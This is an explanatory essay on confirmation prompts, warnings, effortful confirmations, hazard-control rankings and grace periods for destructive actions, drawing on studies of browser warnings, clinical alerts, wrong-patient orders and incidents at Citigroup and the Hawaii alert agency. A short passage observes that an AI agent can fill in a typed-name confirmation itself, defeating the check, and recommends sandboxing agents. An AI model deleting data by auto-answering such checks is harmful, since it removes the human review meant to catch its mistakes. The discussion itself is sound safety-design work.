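Herley's most striking example is the certificate error. A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate, and the browser warns the user if the certificate has expired, belongs to another name or was issued by the site itself. The warning is meant to protect people from impostors, but attackers seldom triggered it, because most fake sites had no certificate and the few that did had a valid one. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically 100 percent of these warnings were false alarms.

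The evidence for that figure is weaker than it sounds. People who turn back at a warning never find out what would have happened, so there is little record of warnings preventing harm. Still, nearly every certificate error that ordinary users met came from a legitimate site with a badly maintained certificate, so they could learn from experience that continuing was safe.

Similarly, if one deletion in a hundred is a mistake, as in the cost model, a confirmation prompt at every deletion is unnecessary 99 times out of 100.

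Herley also thinks that experts focus on the worst case while users respond to the average one. He estimated that 0.37 percent of users a year fall for phishing, in which a fake site tricks them into giving up a password. A victim's loss is therefore about 270 times the average across all users. American banks also refunded most stolen money, so users themselves lost even less. This part of the argument applies poorly to the photographer, because nobody will compensate her for losing 900 wedding pictures. The average loss can be large even when errors are rare, if each error is bad enough.

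Showing that it is rational to ignore warnings does not show that people ignore them because they have reasoned about it. People also become habituated to stimuli that have led to nothing in the past, which is sensible but requires no thought. As long as the warnings are false, habituated users behave the same way as users who have reasoned about whether to ignore them. But when a true warning appears and something about it looks wrong, the users who reason have at least a chance of noticing, while the habituated users may not see it.

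### Browser warnings that people heed

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested whether people ignore browser warnings, using more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users past about a quarter. They continued past certificate warnings more often, a third of the time in Firefox and 70.2 percent of the time in Chrome.

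These results refute the claim that nobody pays attention to warnings. They also show that any single figure for how often people ignore warnings is misleading, since users of two browsers responded so differently to warnings about the same kind of problem.

Design probably accounts for some of the difference. Herley described how Firefox 3 required several pages and clicks to get past a certificate error, whereas Chrome required a single click. But Firefox could also remember an exception permanently, so its users saw the same warning less often. The two browsers' users may have differed in other ways too, so comparing the products doesn't show how much of the gap came from the extra clicks.

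The field data are consistent with habituation and in one respect support it. Kirwan and colleagues point out that people were least likely to heed warnings about the most common type of certificate error, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of warning fatigue. The result fits Herley's account about as well. Malware warnings were much more likely than certificate warnings to be true, and people heeded them more.

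A low click-through rate also doesn't mean that people read the text, since someone can leave a page without reading the warning because a red screen frightened her. Someone who continues isn't necessarily careless, since she may already know that her employer's internal site has an expired certificate.

Malware warnings are rare and unexpected, whereas people usually expect a deletion prompt. Akhawe and Felt's results are therefore more encouraging about rare, accurate warnings than about routine confirmation prompts.

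### Drug alerts in medicine

Doctors who prescribe by computer see alerts about allergies, high doses and dangerous drug combinations. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and reported that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of safety alerts.

Those figures count every override, including the correct ones. A doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble, or may plan to monitor the interaction. The reviewers accepted that overriding an alert is often justified. A high override rate can therefore result from inattentive users or from bad alerts, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

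In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish between explanations for alert fatigue by analyzing the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent for each additional reminder in a patient encounter, and by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

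But when the researchers followed a newly introduced alert, they found no sign of the decline in clinicians' responses over time that simple habituation predicts. The results fit better with clinicians having reasons to disregard alerts, since a repeated reminder about the same patient rarely contains anything new, and having to sort useful reminders from useless ones makes all of them harder to use.

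This contradicts the app store experiment less than it might seem to. Clinicians may see a particular new alert too rarely to get used to it. The medical data are also observational, and patients who trigger many reminders are likely to be more complicated in other ways. Both kinds of evidence support sending people fewer uninformative messages, whatever the mechanism.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

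On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the dollar value, creating a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm in 2024 and described the incident in their final notices.

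The trading system displayed a pop-up containing 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader dismissed the whole list without scrolling down, which the system allowed.

The box would have been hard to use even for someone who had never seen it before, because the screen showed only about 2.5 percent of the list. Nobody measured the trader's attention, so it is unclear whether habituation explains what he did, and he may have had good reason to expect a long list of trivial messages. A single line could have given him the useful comparison, between the $58 million he wanted to sell and the $444 billion he was about to sell.

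Other controls didn't depend on him reading anything. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket, but the firm had no block that would have rejected the entire order, so the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the day.

The slicing also limited the mistaken sale. When the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges. This was less than 1 percent of the amount it had received, but still about 24 times what he had meant to sell.

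## Confirmations that demand effort or a second person

The Citigroup trader could dismiss 711 warnings unread because closing the box took one click. An effortful confirmation requires more than a click, such as typing the name of the thing to be deleted. It slows down every correct action in the hope that people will look at what they are about to do. Researchers have tested effortful confirmations on real hospital orders, so the evidence about them is better than the evidence on most of the dispute between prompts and undo.

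### Five ways to interrupt a practised click

The simplest design is a forced wait, in which the software disables the OK button for a few seconds so that a habitual second click does nothing. This gives the photographer who has just asked to delete "Okafor wedding" time to read the name, though she may not read it.

In a swiping design, the user has to drag the mouse pointer across the important words before the button works, which makes it hard not to look at them. Other designs make the user type the name of the affected folder, or re-enter details about the target, such as a patient's initials and age. The software can also require agreement from a second person, who may know something the user doesn't.

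Having to type the folder's name will catch the photographer's slip if she types it from memory. She wants to delete "Okafor wedding test" but has selected "Okafor wedding", so the name she types won't match and the software will refuse to delete the folder. If the dialog displays the selected folder's name and she copies it, the names will match, and she will have to notice the missing word herself.

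| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forced wait | Slips and lapses that come to mind within seconds | Anything she sees no reason to reconsider |
| Swiping over the key text | Description errors, if the text identifies the target | Mistakes, and lapses the text doesn't mention |
| Typing the name | Description errors, especially if she types from memory | Mistakes about what the named thing contains |
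| Re-entering details | Description errors between targets with similar names | The wrong action on the right target |
| Approval by a second person | Slips, lapses and mistakes, if that person checks independently | Errors that both people share |

All five should stop most capture errors, since someone who never meant to delete anything is unlikely to type a name to confirm the deletion.

### Orders for the wrong patient

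A doctor who orders a drug by computer may have the wrong patient's chart open, which is a description error. To count such errors, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched hospital records for orders that a clinician placed, promptly cancelled and then entered for a different patient. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the cancellation had to come within ten minutes and the new order within another ten. Interviews with the clinicians confirmed that 170 of 223 such events, or 76 percent, were orders for the wrong patient.

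By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders, according to Columbia University. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine such errors a year at an average hospital.

The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and confirmed them with a single click. Another had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age before reaching the order screen. The third had no extra check.

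Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the single click reduced the odds of a cancelled and re-entered order by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 28), and requiring re-entry reduced them by 40 percent (29 to 50). Because these errors are rare, the reduction in odds nearly equals the reduction in the error rate, so the two figures can serve as rough catch rates. The single click's 16 percent is close to the catch rate of one error in five assumed in the cost model for prompts and undo.

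*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds in the trial. With the trial's catch rates, the model gives an average loss per deletion of 36 seconds with no safeguard, 32.2 seconds with a 2-second click, and 28.2 seconds with re-entry. Re-entry has a lower average loss than the click once an error wastes more than about half an hour.

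Errors in the hospitals were much rarer than the one in a hundred assumed in the model. If every session contained a single order, re-entry would take about eight hours of clinicians' time for each error it prevented. If sessions contained several orders, the time per prevented error would be proportionally lower. Whether eight hours is justified depends on the severity of the error, since it is a lot of time for preventing a duplicate blood test but very little for preventing a fatal dose.

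Green and colleagues (2015) tested a forced wait in five emergency departments in New York City. Prescribers had to confirm the patient's identity and couldn't close the alert for 2.5 seconds. The alert displayed the patient's full name, birth date and medical record number, according to The Hospitalist. NEJM Journal Watch reports that orders for the wrong patient fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Doctors usually took longer than the minimum, so preventing one error took 1.5 hours of their time. The check added an average of 2.1 minutes to a shift, so those 1.5 hours were spread over about 43 shifts.

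Errors were more than three times as frequent in these emergency departments as in Adelman's hospitals, so a few seconds per order prevented more of them. The 30 percent reduction was also nearly twice what Adelman's single click achieved, which suggests that the wait helped. But Green's study wasn't randomized, and the hospitals and alerts differed, so it can't isolate the effect of the 2.5-second wait.

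A smaller emergency department project had clinicians re-enter the patient's initials and year of birth. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports 35 percent fewer near misses over eight weeks, while re-entry time fell from 6.2 to 4.0 seconds with practice. The faster re-entry could be an early sign that typing the details was becoming as automatic as a click, but eight weeks is too short to tell.

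All three studies counted only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. This weakness matters for the comparison with undo, which handles those errors well. Nobody knows whether re-entry also prevents 40 percent of the errors that go unnoticed. It might, since the wrong chart is open in either case. But clinicians who would notice an error ten minutes later may also be more likely to catch it at the prompt, in which case re-entry would prevent a smaller share of unnoticed errors.

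Making patients easier to tell apart can work about as well as making clinicians prove they have identified the right one. A newborn intensive care unit replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", using the mother's first name. Columbia University reports that the odds of a near miss fell by 36 percent, although this was a before-and-after comparison in one unit. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2,558,746 orders, likewise found fewer errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph, which, like the new names, added no step to placing an order.

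### Swiping and typing after many repetitions

The hospital trials show that effort helps, but not how quickly people get used to it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several designs, first on people who had never seen them and then on people who had just seen them many times.

In the first experiment, participants thought they were reviewing online games. The third game appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight plugin, and participants saw a fake dialog for installing it. Some saw the publisher's name as "Microsoft Corporation" and others as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". The misspelling made almost no difference with an ordinary dialog, as 63 percent of those who saw the correct name approved the installation, compared with 61 percent of those who saw the misspelled one.

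When people had to type the publisher's name before installing, 60 percent installed the genuine version but only 32 percent installed the suspicious one. A five-second wait, during which a yellow highlight moved towards the publisher's name, worked about as well, with rates of 60 and 31 percent. An extra pop-up that asked people to look at the name was much less effective. People could dismiss it by clicking OK, and 55 percent of those shown it still installed the suspicious version.

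Effort can also deter people from safe actions. In the second experiment, a game asked for permission to store data. Having to type cut approval of a dangerous request, for access to all files, from 51 percent to 7, but it also cut approval of a harmless one, for a website cookie, from 57 percent to 23. These figures are imprecise because the typing groups had only about 30 people each. Doubling the forced wait from five seconds to ten reduced approval of the harmless request as much as the dangerous one, so the extra wait seems to have worn people down without making them more discerning.

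In the third experiment, the text of a familiar dialog changed to tell people to press No to finish early. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately, compared with 59 percent when the dialog used a forced wait and a highlight, 58 percent when it required swiping, and 74 percent when it required typing. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because people had to learn what to do, but with practice the median fell below five seconds.

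That experiment couldn't measure how far attention had fallen, because every participant had seen the dialog many times before the change. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues therefore varied the number of repetitions. As repetitions increased, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third with an ordinary dialog but didn't fall with the two designs that made people interact with the changing text.

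In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated this with the ordinary dialog and swiping. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary dialog, 2014 | Swiping, 2014 | Ordinary dialog, 2019 | Swiping, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

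In the replication, attention to the swiped text did decline by more than chance would easily explain, but after 20 repetitions swiping was still about two and a half times as effective as the ordinary dialog. Swiping probably slows habituation rather than preventing it.

Busse and colleagues also ran a version with money at stake, because people in the earlier experiments lost almost nothing by clicking wrongly. Participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they opened from a trusted sender, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they opened one from an unknown sender. The prospect of losing money reduced the share of wrong clicks by 12 to 14 percentage points. With an ordinary dialog, the share was 16 points higher after participants had seen 20 dialogs than after they had seen one, but swiping offset nearly all of that increase.

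The laboratory evidence favors designs that make people interact with the important text, although findings differ on how long the benefit lasts. These habituation experiments took only minutes, so their participants got far less practice than someone who types a folder's name every working day for a year.

### Whether typing a name distracts from the decision

In an article for A List Apart, Aza Raskin objects that typing distracts people from the decision. He bases this on an example from the game Guild Wars, where a player deleting a character must click a button and then type the character's name. He calls this kind of prompt "little better than a normal warning". He also finds such prompts annoying and slow, but concedes that this hardly matters for something as infrequent as deleting a character.

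The hospital trial contradicts Raskin's main point, since re-entry prevented two and a half times the share of errors that the click did. The fake Silverlight dialog result also counts against it. But in both cases people typed information that the decision depended on, either the patient's identity or the software's publisher. Raskin also objected to prompts that ask for an arbitrary word, such as the *n*th word of a sentence. Neither study tested those, and he may well be right about them.

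Even relevant text doesn't guarantee that people reconsider. With the typing design, 23 of the 31 people who installed the suspicious software could later pick out "Miicr0s0ft" from a list, so they had read the name and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that people who did this often felt safe because they had antivirus software.

HTTPie's loss of its GitHub stars in 2022 is a purer case of a failed typed confirmation. HTTPie is a program for sending web requests, and about 54,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had starred the project to bookmark it or show approval. Its creator, Jakub Roztočil, wanted to hide an empty profile page. GitHub keeps a person's profile page in a repository, or project folder, named after the person's account. Roztočil assumed that organizations' pages worked the same way and chose "httpie/httpie", which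 was the repository for the program itself.

GitHub asked him to type the repository's name before making it private, and he typed it correctly. The change removed the repository's stars, and making it public again didn't bring them back. By his account, GitHub declined to restore them, although it had once done so for one of its own projects.

This was a rule-based mistake. Roztočil intended to enter that name, so he would have passed the check whether he typed it from memory or copied it. He complained afterwards that GitHub displayed the same warning for an empty repository as for one with tens of thousands of stars. A dialog showing "You will lose 54,000 stars" would have contradicted his belief that he was hiding an empty page.

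### What a second person adds

On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill at a change of shift. His recorded message included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". The officer later said he had heard only the second phrase and believed the attack was real.

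The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked yes. The same prompt appeared for tests and real alerts. If his account is true, this was also a mistake, and he would have typed "missile alert" just as willingly. Other officers on duty had understood that it was a drill, and any of them could have corrected him, but the agency's procedures let one person both issue and confirm an alert.

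Two-person approval is valuable when the second person has information the first lacks. Suppose that re-entry catches 40 percent of errors and a colleague independently catches 40 percent of the rest. Together they miss 36 percent. But if the colleague approves because she trusts the first person to have checked, they still miss 60 percent, and the first person may check less carefully because he is counting on her. The clinicians in Adelman's and Green's trials checked their own work, so those trials don't measure how many errors a second person would catch. The Hawaii investigation shows that colleagues had the necessary knowledge, but not that they would have spoken up in the few minutes they believed a real attack would allow.

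The agency also had no correction ready for a false alert. Its staff could stop the system from repeating the warning, but they couldn't recall it from people's phones, and they took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. Afterwards, the agency required two officers to approve every alert and test, and it prepared a correction in advance, which is useful even if both officers approve a false alert by mistake.

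### When a program answers the prompt

Programmers have long automated the answers to confirmation prompts. Unix systems include a command called "yes", which prints "y" repeatedly so that a script can get through every prompt from another program. Typing a name is almost as easy to automate. A script that deletes a folder already has the folder's name and can supply it to both the delete command and the prompt. If the script has selected the wrong folder, it will enter that folder's name at the prompt, and the check will pass.

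An AI agent is in much the same position. If the photographer's agent decides to delete "Okafor wedding", it has just written that name and can write it again when the software requires it. The agent might reconsider during the extra step, but a matching name isn't evidence that it did. Likewise, a forced wait doesn't make a script reconsider.

Typing the name works as a check only if the photographer does it herself, preferably from her own knowledge of what she wants deleted. If the agent fills in the box, she can confirm with a single click, as in an ordinary dialog.

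## Where warnings rank among hazard controls

Confirming an action with a single click, a typed name or a colleague's approval works only if somebody pays attention every time. Workplace safety specialists face the same problem with chemicals and machinery. They rank safeguards partly by how little each one depends on attention, and they put warnings near the bottom.

### Design out, guard, warn

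One widely used ranking comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five kinds of control, in order of preference:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
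3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from workers, for example with barriers or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, rest breaks or limits on who may enter a dangerous area.
5. Personal protective equipment includes respirators and hard hats.

NIOSH prefers the first three because they work "without significant human interaction". The other two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors, and a respirator protects only a worker who wears it correctly. But NIOSH says the last two can also be effective, and that employers must provide protective equipment when other controls don't reduce exposure enough.

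Machine designers follow a shorter, three-step rule from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They should first make the machine safe, then add safeguards such as guards and interlocks, and only then rely on information for the user, such as warning signs and handbooks. An interlock blocks an action while some condition holds, as when a machine won't start with its cover open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) explains that safety built into a machine is likely to last, whereas even a good guard may fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. The 2010 edition keeps this order, according to *3-step Method*, a guide from the industrial sensor maker Keyence.

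A confirmation prompt is a kind of warning, because it protects the user through the information it gives her. It resembles a guard in that it blocks the command until she answers, but she can dismiss it with one click without reading it.

### The steps between a warning and a safe act

A warning prevents an error only if the person notices it, understands it, believes that it applies to her and then does the safe thing. Suppose that each step succeeds nine times in ten when the previous ones have succeeded. The catch rate is then

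0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66.

So a warning that does well at every step still misses a third of the errors. Rewriting it so that everybody understands it raises the catch rate only to 73 percent. If people are so used to the warning that only three in ten notice it, the catch rate falls to 22 percent, and wording that everybody understands would raise that only to 24 percent.

An interlock also helps only if somebody has installed it, it works, and nobody has bypassed it. If each of these conditions is also 90 percent likely, the interlock has a 73 percent chance of being in working order. On average, it's then only slightly better than the warning.

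The difference is greater when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten wrong deletions come up over the years, and people's responses to the warning are independent each time. The chance that the warning stops all ten is 0.66 to the tenth power, or about 1.5 percent. The interlock stops all ten if it keeps working throughout, which has a probability of 73 percent.

These figures are only illustrative, and an interlock can break between deletions. Still, a company can test an interlock in advance and repair it, but it can't test in advance whether an engineer will be paying attention on a given day.

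### Deleting a production database

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to delete an old test database but selects the production database, the live one that holds all the customers' orders. NIOSH wrote its ranks for physical hazards, so applying them to software takes some judgement. The table shows one reasonable way to do it.

| Rank | Safeguard for the database | What must go right when she tries to delete it |
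|---|---|---|
| Elimination | No credential in use can delete it | Nothing |
| Substitution | The delete command moves it to an archive | Nothing |
| Engineering control | An interlock blocks deletion while the database is in use | The shop's software must be connected to it |
| Warning | A prompt asks whether to delete it | She must read the name and realize that it's wrong |
| Administrative control | A written policy requires a colleague's approval | She must remember the policy and know that it applies |

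A credential is a password or digital key that gives a person or program certain permissions. If no credential the company uses includes permission to delete the production database, the engineer's command will fail however careless she is. Running an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the production database, gives similar protection against the agent's mistakes.

Giving the powerful credential only to senior engineers is a weaker measure than having no such credential. NIOSH classes limits on access to dangerous machinery as an administrative control, and senior engineers can select the wrong database too. If no such credential exists, an administrator can probably still create one. Having to create it first makes an accidental deletion much less likely, but it doesn't protect against an administrator who wrongly believes that the company no longer needs the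 data.

Archiving, a form of soft delete, replaces a dangerous command with a safer one. NIOSH advises employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the old ones. That advice is good here too, because the archive costs money to store and may keep customers' personal data that the company had meant to erase.

The interlock would stop this slip because the production database is in use and the test database isn't. It would be less reliable if the engineer could override it with a "force" option. NIOSH says the best engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them and don't make the work harder. These aims are connected, since an interlock that often blocks legitimate deletions gives engineers a reason to force every deletion.

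NIOSH would probably rank the prompt and the policy equally, but the prompt seems better because it appears at the right moment, while the engineer has to remember the policy.

Companies may still choose prompts because they are easier to add later. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution can be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage, but are often the hardest to introduce into an existing process. If a dozen old scripts use the powerful credential, removing it means changing all of them, whereas a programmer can add a prompt in an afternoon.

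### Where undo fits

Undo doesn't have an obvious place in the table because it doesn't prevent the deletion, but it does lower the severity of the harm. IDEC, which makes industrial switches, explains that risk reduction under ISO's standard can mean lowering the probability of harm, its severity or both.

The closest workplace equivalent to undo may be a fall protection system. IHSA's *Make safer decisions with the hierarchy of controls*, a Canadian safety guide, classes these systems as protective equipment because they can stop a falling worker from hitting the ground but don't prevent the fall. By this analogy, undo would rank below the confirmation prompt.

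Ranking backups with protective equipment such as harnesses seems too low. A worker has to put on a harness and attach it every time, but a backup can run every night without anyone's help, which makes it more like a safety net under the whole building site. Some healthcare organizations use a ranking called the action hierarchy. According to *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy* (Wood and Wiegmann, 2020), the hierarchy's strong actions include those that reduce the consequences of an error as well as those that prevent it.

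Undo still depends on somebody noticing the loss in time. A missing production database is easy to notice because the shop stops working, but a single customer's missing order is much harder.

Another, more basic reason to be careful with the analogy is that the workplace ranking deals with injuries. Prevention has to come first there because nobody can restore a worker's hand to exactly what it was before the accident. A company that can completely restore a deleted database in five minutes has much less reason to prevent the deletion. The ranking therefore applies best to irreversible actions, where the Raskins' and Platt's case for undo is weakest.

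### Evidence from workplace injuries

The best evidence for the ranking comes from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. It found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when the controls didn't depend on a "decision-to-use" at the workplace. Its pooled analysis of three controlled studies of teaching alone found no significant effect (odds ratio 0.90, 95 percent confidence interval 0.56 to 1.46).

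A control may work better when nobody has to choose it, and studies of hospital needles fit this idea. In two studies, hospitals introduced safer devices and removed the old ones, and needlestick injuries fell by 51 percent in one and 80 percent in the other. In a third, a Texas hospital introduced safer devices but staff could still get the old ones, and injuries fell by only 22 percent. Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that access to the old devices may explain the smaller effect. However, the hospitals and devices differed, and the reviewers rated the Texas study as lower quality.

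An engineering control can also greatly reduce one hazard but do little about others. A safer container for used needles and blades reduced the odds of container-related injuries by 82 percent, but the odds of injuries from sharp objects in general fell by only 15 percent. Similarly, removing the credential that can delete the production database does not protect the company's other files.

Some lower-ranked controls did well. At a Swedish telephone company, driver training reduced the odds of an accident by 40 percent, and group discussions about road safety by 47 percent. The reviewers worried that the discussions might have changed which accidents drivers reported. The company had also agreed to follow up on the drivers' suggestions, which may have contributed to the reduction.

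Protective equipment doesn't always rank last either. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain*, a review of ways to keep workers cool, found that changing the environment worked best and clothing came second.

The evidence supports the general order reasonably well for physical injuries, but the effects within each rank vary a lot. About a third of the studies in Dyreborg's review were of high quality and a quarter of moderate quality, and the searches ended in 2015. The review covered injuries from workplace accidents, so applying its results to deleted data is an inference from how the controls work.

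### Medication safety and the objection from healthcare

Hospitals use similar rankings to decide how to prevent medication errors and other accidents. Lan, Weatherby and colleagues (2025), in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations*, describe one at a Toronto hospital group. It ranks forcing functions and automation above checklists, double checks and training. A forcing function makes people take a safe step before they can continue. The paper cites the Institute for Safe Medication Practices for the principle that the best measures make it hard to do the job wrong and easy to do it right.

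Sources rank medication warnings differently. *Pharmaceutical Interventions for Inpatients with Liver Cirrhosis and Liver Transplantation*, a systematic review, gives software that warns about an overdose as an example of an engineering control. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident*, used the action hierarchy, in which warnings and double checks are weak. The lower rank seems right if a doctor can dismiss the warning, given how often clinicians override drug alerts. Software that refused to process a dangerous dose would deserve the higher rank of engineering control.

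Hospitals mostly choose controls from the lower ranks. Lea and colleagues collected 4,579 recommendations that hospitals made after investigating accidents. Training accounted for more than a quarter, and of the recommendations that fitted the action hierarchy, fewer than 7 percent fell into its strong category. But none of the studies they reviewed reported fully on whether the accidents happened again, and Lea and colleagues say that healthcare uses such hierarchies "with minimal empirical evidence".

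Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, question whether the ranking suits healthcare. They classified 42 controls that teams at four British hospitals had planned, mostly to improve medication safety or the treatment of sepsis and blood clots. Under NIOSH's ranking, 35 were administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. Liberati and colleagues give three arguments against concluding from the ranks alone that the hospitals chose badly.

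They argue that a single rank can contain very different controls. "Training" may mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both. The hospital trial of wrong-patient orders supports this, since re-entering the patient's details prevented far more errors than a single click, although both are confirmation prompts.

They also say that a control has to fit the hazard. If nurses make errors because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. They point out that the ranks don't cover how a hospital introduces and maintains a control, including whether managers and influential clinicians support it.

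These are good reasons not to treat a rank as a measurement. But Liberati and colleagues classified plans and didn't measure outcomes, so their study doesn't show that the 35 administrative controls worked. Their examples also don't refute the idea that dependence on people is a weakness. One of the six engineering controls was software that held back each prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The software made sure each check happened, but the value of the check still depended on the pharmacist's attention.

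The ranking can be defended as a guide to choosing controls, whose effects hospitals still have to measure. A training module in TM Magazine's *Using the hierarchy of controls* tells healthcare staff to start as near the top as is reasonable and move down when a change isn't feasible. Liberati and colleagues accept that the ranking may be useful for structured brainstorming, and cite a tool of this kind that helped people think of more controls and a wider variety of them.

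Fray, Jun and Hignett (2026), in *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, likewise use the ranking to consider which measures are likely to work. They also cite a review in which educating patients and staff reduced hospital falls, while bed alarms did not. A bed alarm works as a warning, because a nurse has to hear it and reach the patient in time, so this finding need not count against ranking equipment above education.

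The reply is convincing as long as people keep choice and measurement separate, but they can easily forget to once a hospital starts counting "strong" recommendations. The Toronto group raised its share of system-focused recommendations from 16 to 30 percent. Preventable harm also fell, but Lan and colleagues say they can't attribute this to the ranking because the hospitals were making other changes at the same time.

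For software, the point about fit may matter most. Suppose the engineer wants to delete a database that no program has used for a year, and doesn't know that it holds the only copy of the company's tax records. The interlock will let her delete it because the database isn't in use. A prompt reading "No backup of this database exists" ranks lower, but it has a better chance of stopping her.

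## Delays and grace periods before an action takes effect

An engineer may delete a database in January without knowing that it holds the company's only tax records, and find out in March when the accountant asks for them. If the grace period hasn't ended, she can still cancel the deletion, even if she was sure about it in January.

A system can create this kind of second chance by delaying all or part of an action. With deferred execution, it queues the request and carries it out only after the grace period ends. With soft delete, it hides the data immediately but erases it later. A longer delay raises *u*, the probability in the earlier cost model that a person notices an error in time, but it also has drawbacks.

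### From request to final commitment

Gmail's Undo Send uses deferred execution. When a user clicks Send, Gmail displays "Message sent" and an Undo link but holds the message for a few seconds. Clicking Undo turns the message back into a draft. The default delay is five seconds, according to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023). Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists settings of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. After the delay, the user cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

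Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, waits much longer, from 7 to 30 days, before it deletes an encryption key. AWS requires this wait because a company that loses the key to its encrypted customer records usually loses the records too. The customer chooses the length of the wait, which is 30 days by default, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer.

| Stage | Gmail message | AWS encryption key |
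|---|---|---|
| Request | The user clicks Send | The user schedules the deletion and sets the wait |
| Pending state | Gmail holds the message for 5 to 30 seconds | AWS refuses to encrypt or decrypt with the key for 7 to 30 days |
| Cancellation | Clicking Undo reopens the draft | An authorized user cancels the deletion |
| Final commitment | Gmail sends the message | AWS erases the key |

AWS also asks for confirmation before the wait begins. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a page that lists when each selected key was last used. The user then ticks a box to confirm scheduling the deletion. She may well not know when the key was last used, so this prompt has some chance of catching a mistake. A script can skip the page by sending a command. In the example in AWS's *Use ScheduleKeyDeletion*, a command sets a 15-day wait, and the reply gives the key's state as "PendingDeletion" and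 the exact time of deletion.

### What people can notice while they wait

AWS calls this "scheduling" a key's deletion, but the key stops working immediately, so it works more like a soft delete than like Gmail's delay. This difference affects who can notice an error.

While Gmail holds a message, only the sender knows about it. If she has addressed it to the wrong Anna, that Anna can't write back to say so. The sender has to catch the error herself within a few seconds, with little to help her except Gmail's notice and her memory.

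After a soft delete, other people and programs may try to use the missing item while it can still be restored. If the online shop's software still needs the key, it may fail on the first day, leaving the engineer most of a month to cancel the deletion. AWS suggests setting an alarm that reports any attempt to use the key during the waiting period. The company is in effect testing whether anyone still needs the key, but this may take the shop offline for an hour, whereas a deferred deletion would have caused no disruption until the waiting period ended.

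### Choosing the length of the window

Let *F*(*w*) be the share of errors that people notice within time *w*. As before, *p* is the probability that an action is an error and *L* is the loss if the error stands. Let *k* be the cost of each unit of waiting, averaged over all actions. If cancelling takes almost no effort, the average cost per action is

kw + p[1 − F(w)]L.

Extending the window from *w*₁ to *w*₂ reduces this cost if the loss it averts is greater than the cost of the extra waiting:

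pL[F(w₂) − F(w₁)] > k(w₂ − w₁).

Measurements of *F* are hard to find, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose one email in a hundred is an error that takes 20 minutes to sort out, which makes *pL* 12 seconds per email. Suppose also that a recipient is waiting for one email in twenty, so each second of delay adds an average of 0.05 seconds of waiting per email. The last column shows the results if a recipient is waiting for every email.

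| Delay | Errors noticed in time | Average cost, one recipient in twenty waiting | Average cost, every recipient waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.00 s | 12.00 s |
| 5 s | 40% | 7.45 s | 12.20 s |
| 10 s | 50% | 6.50 s | 16.00 s |
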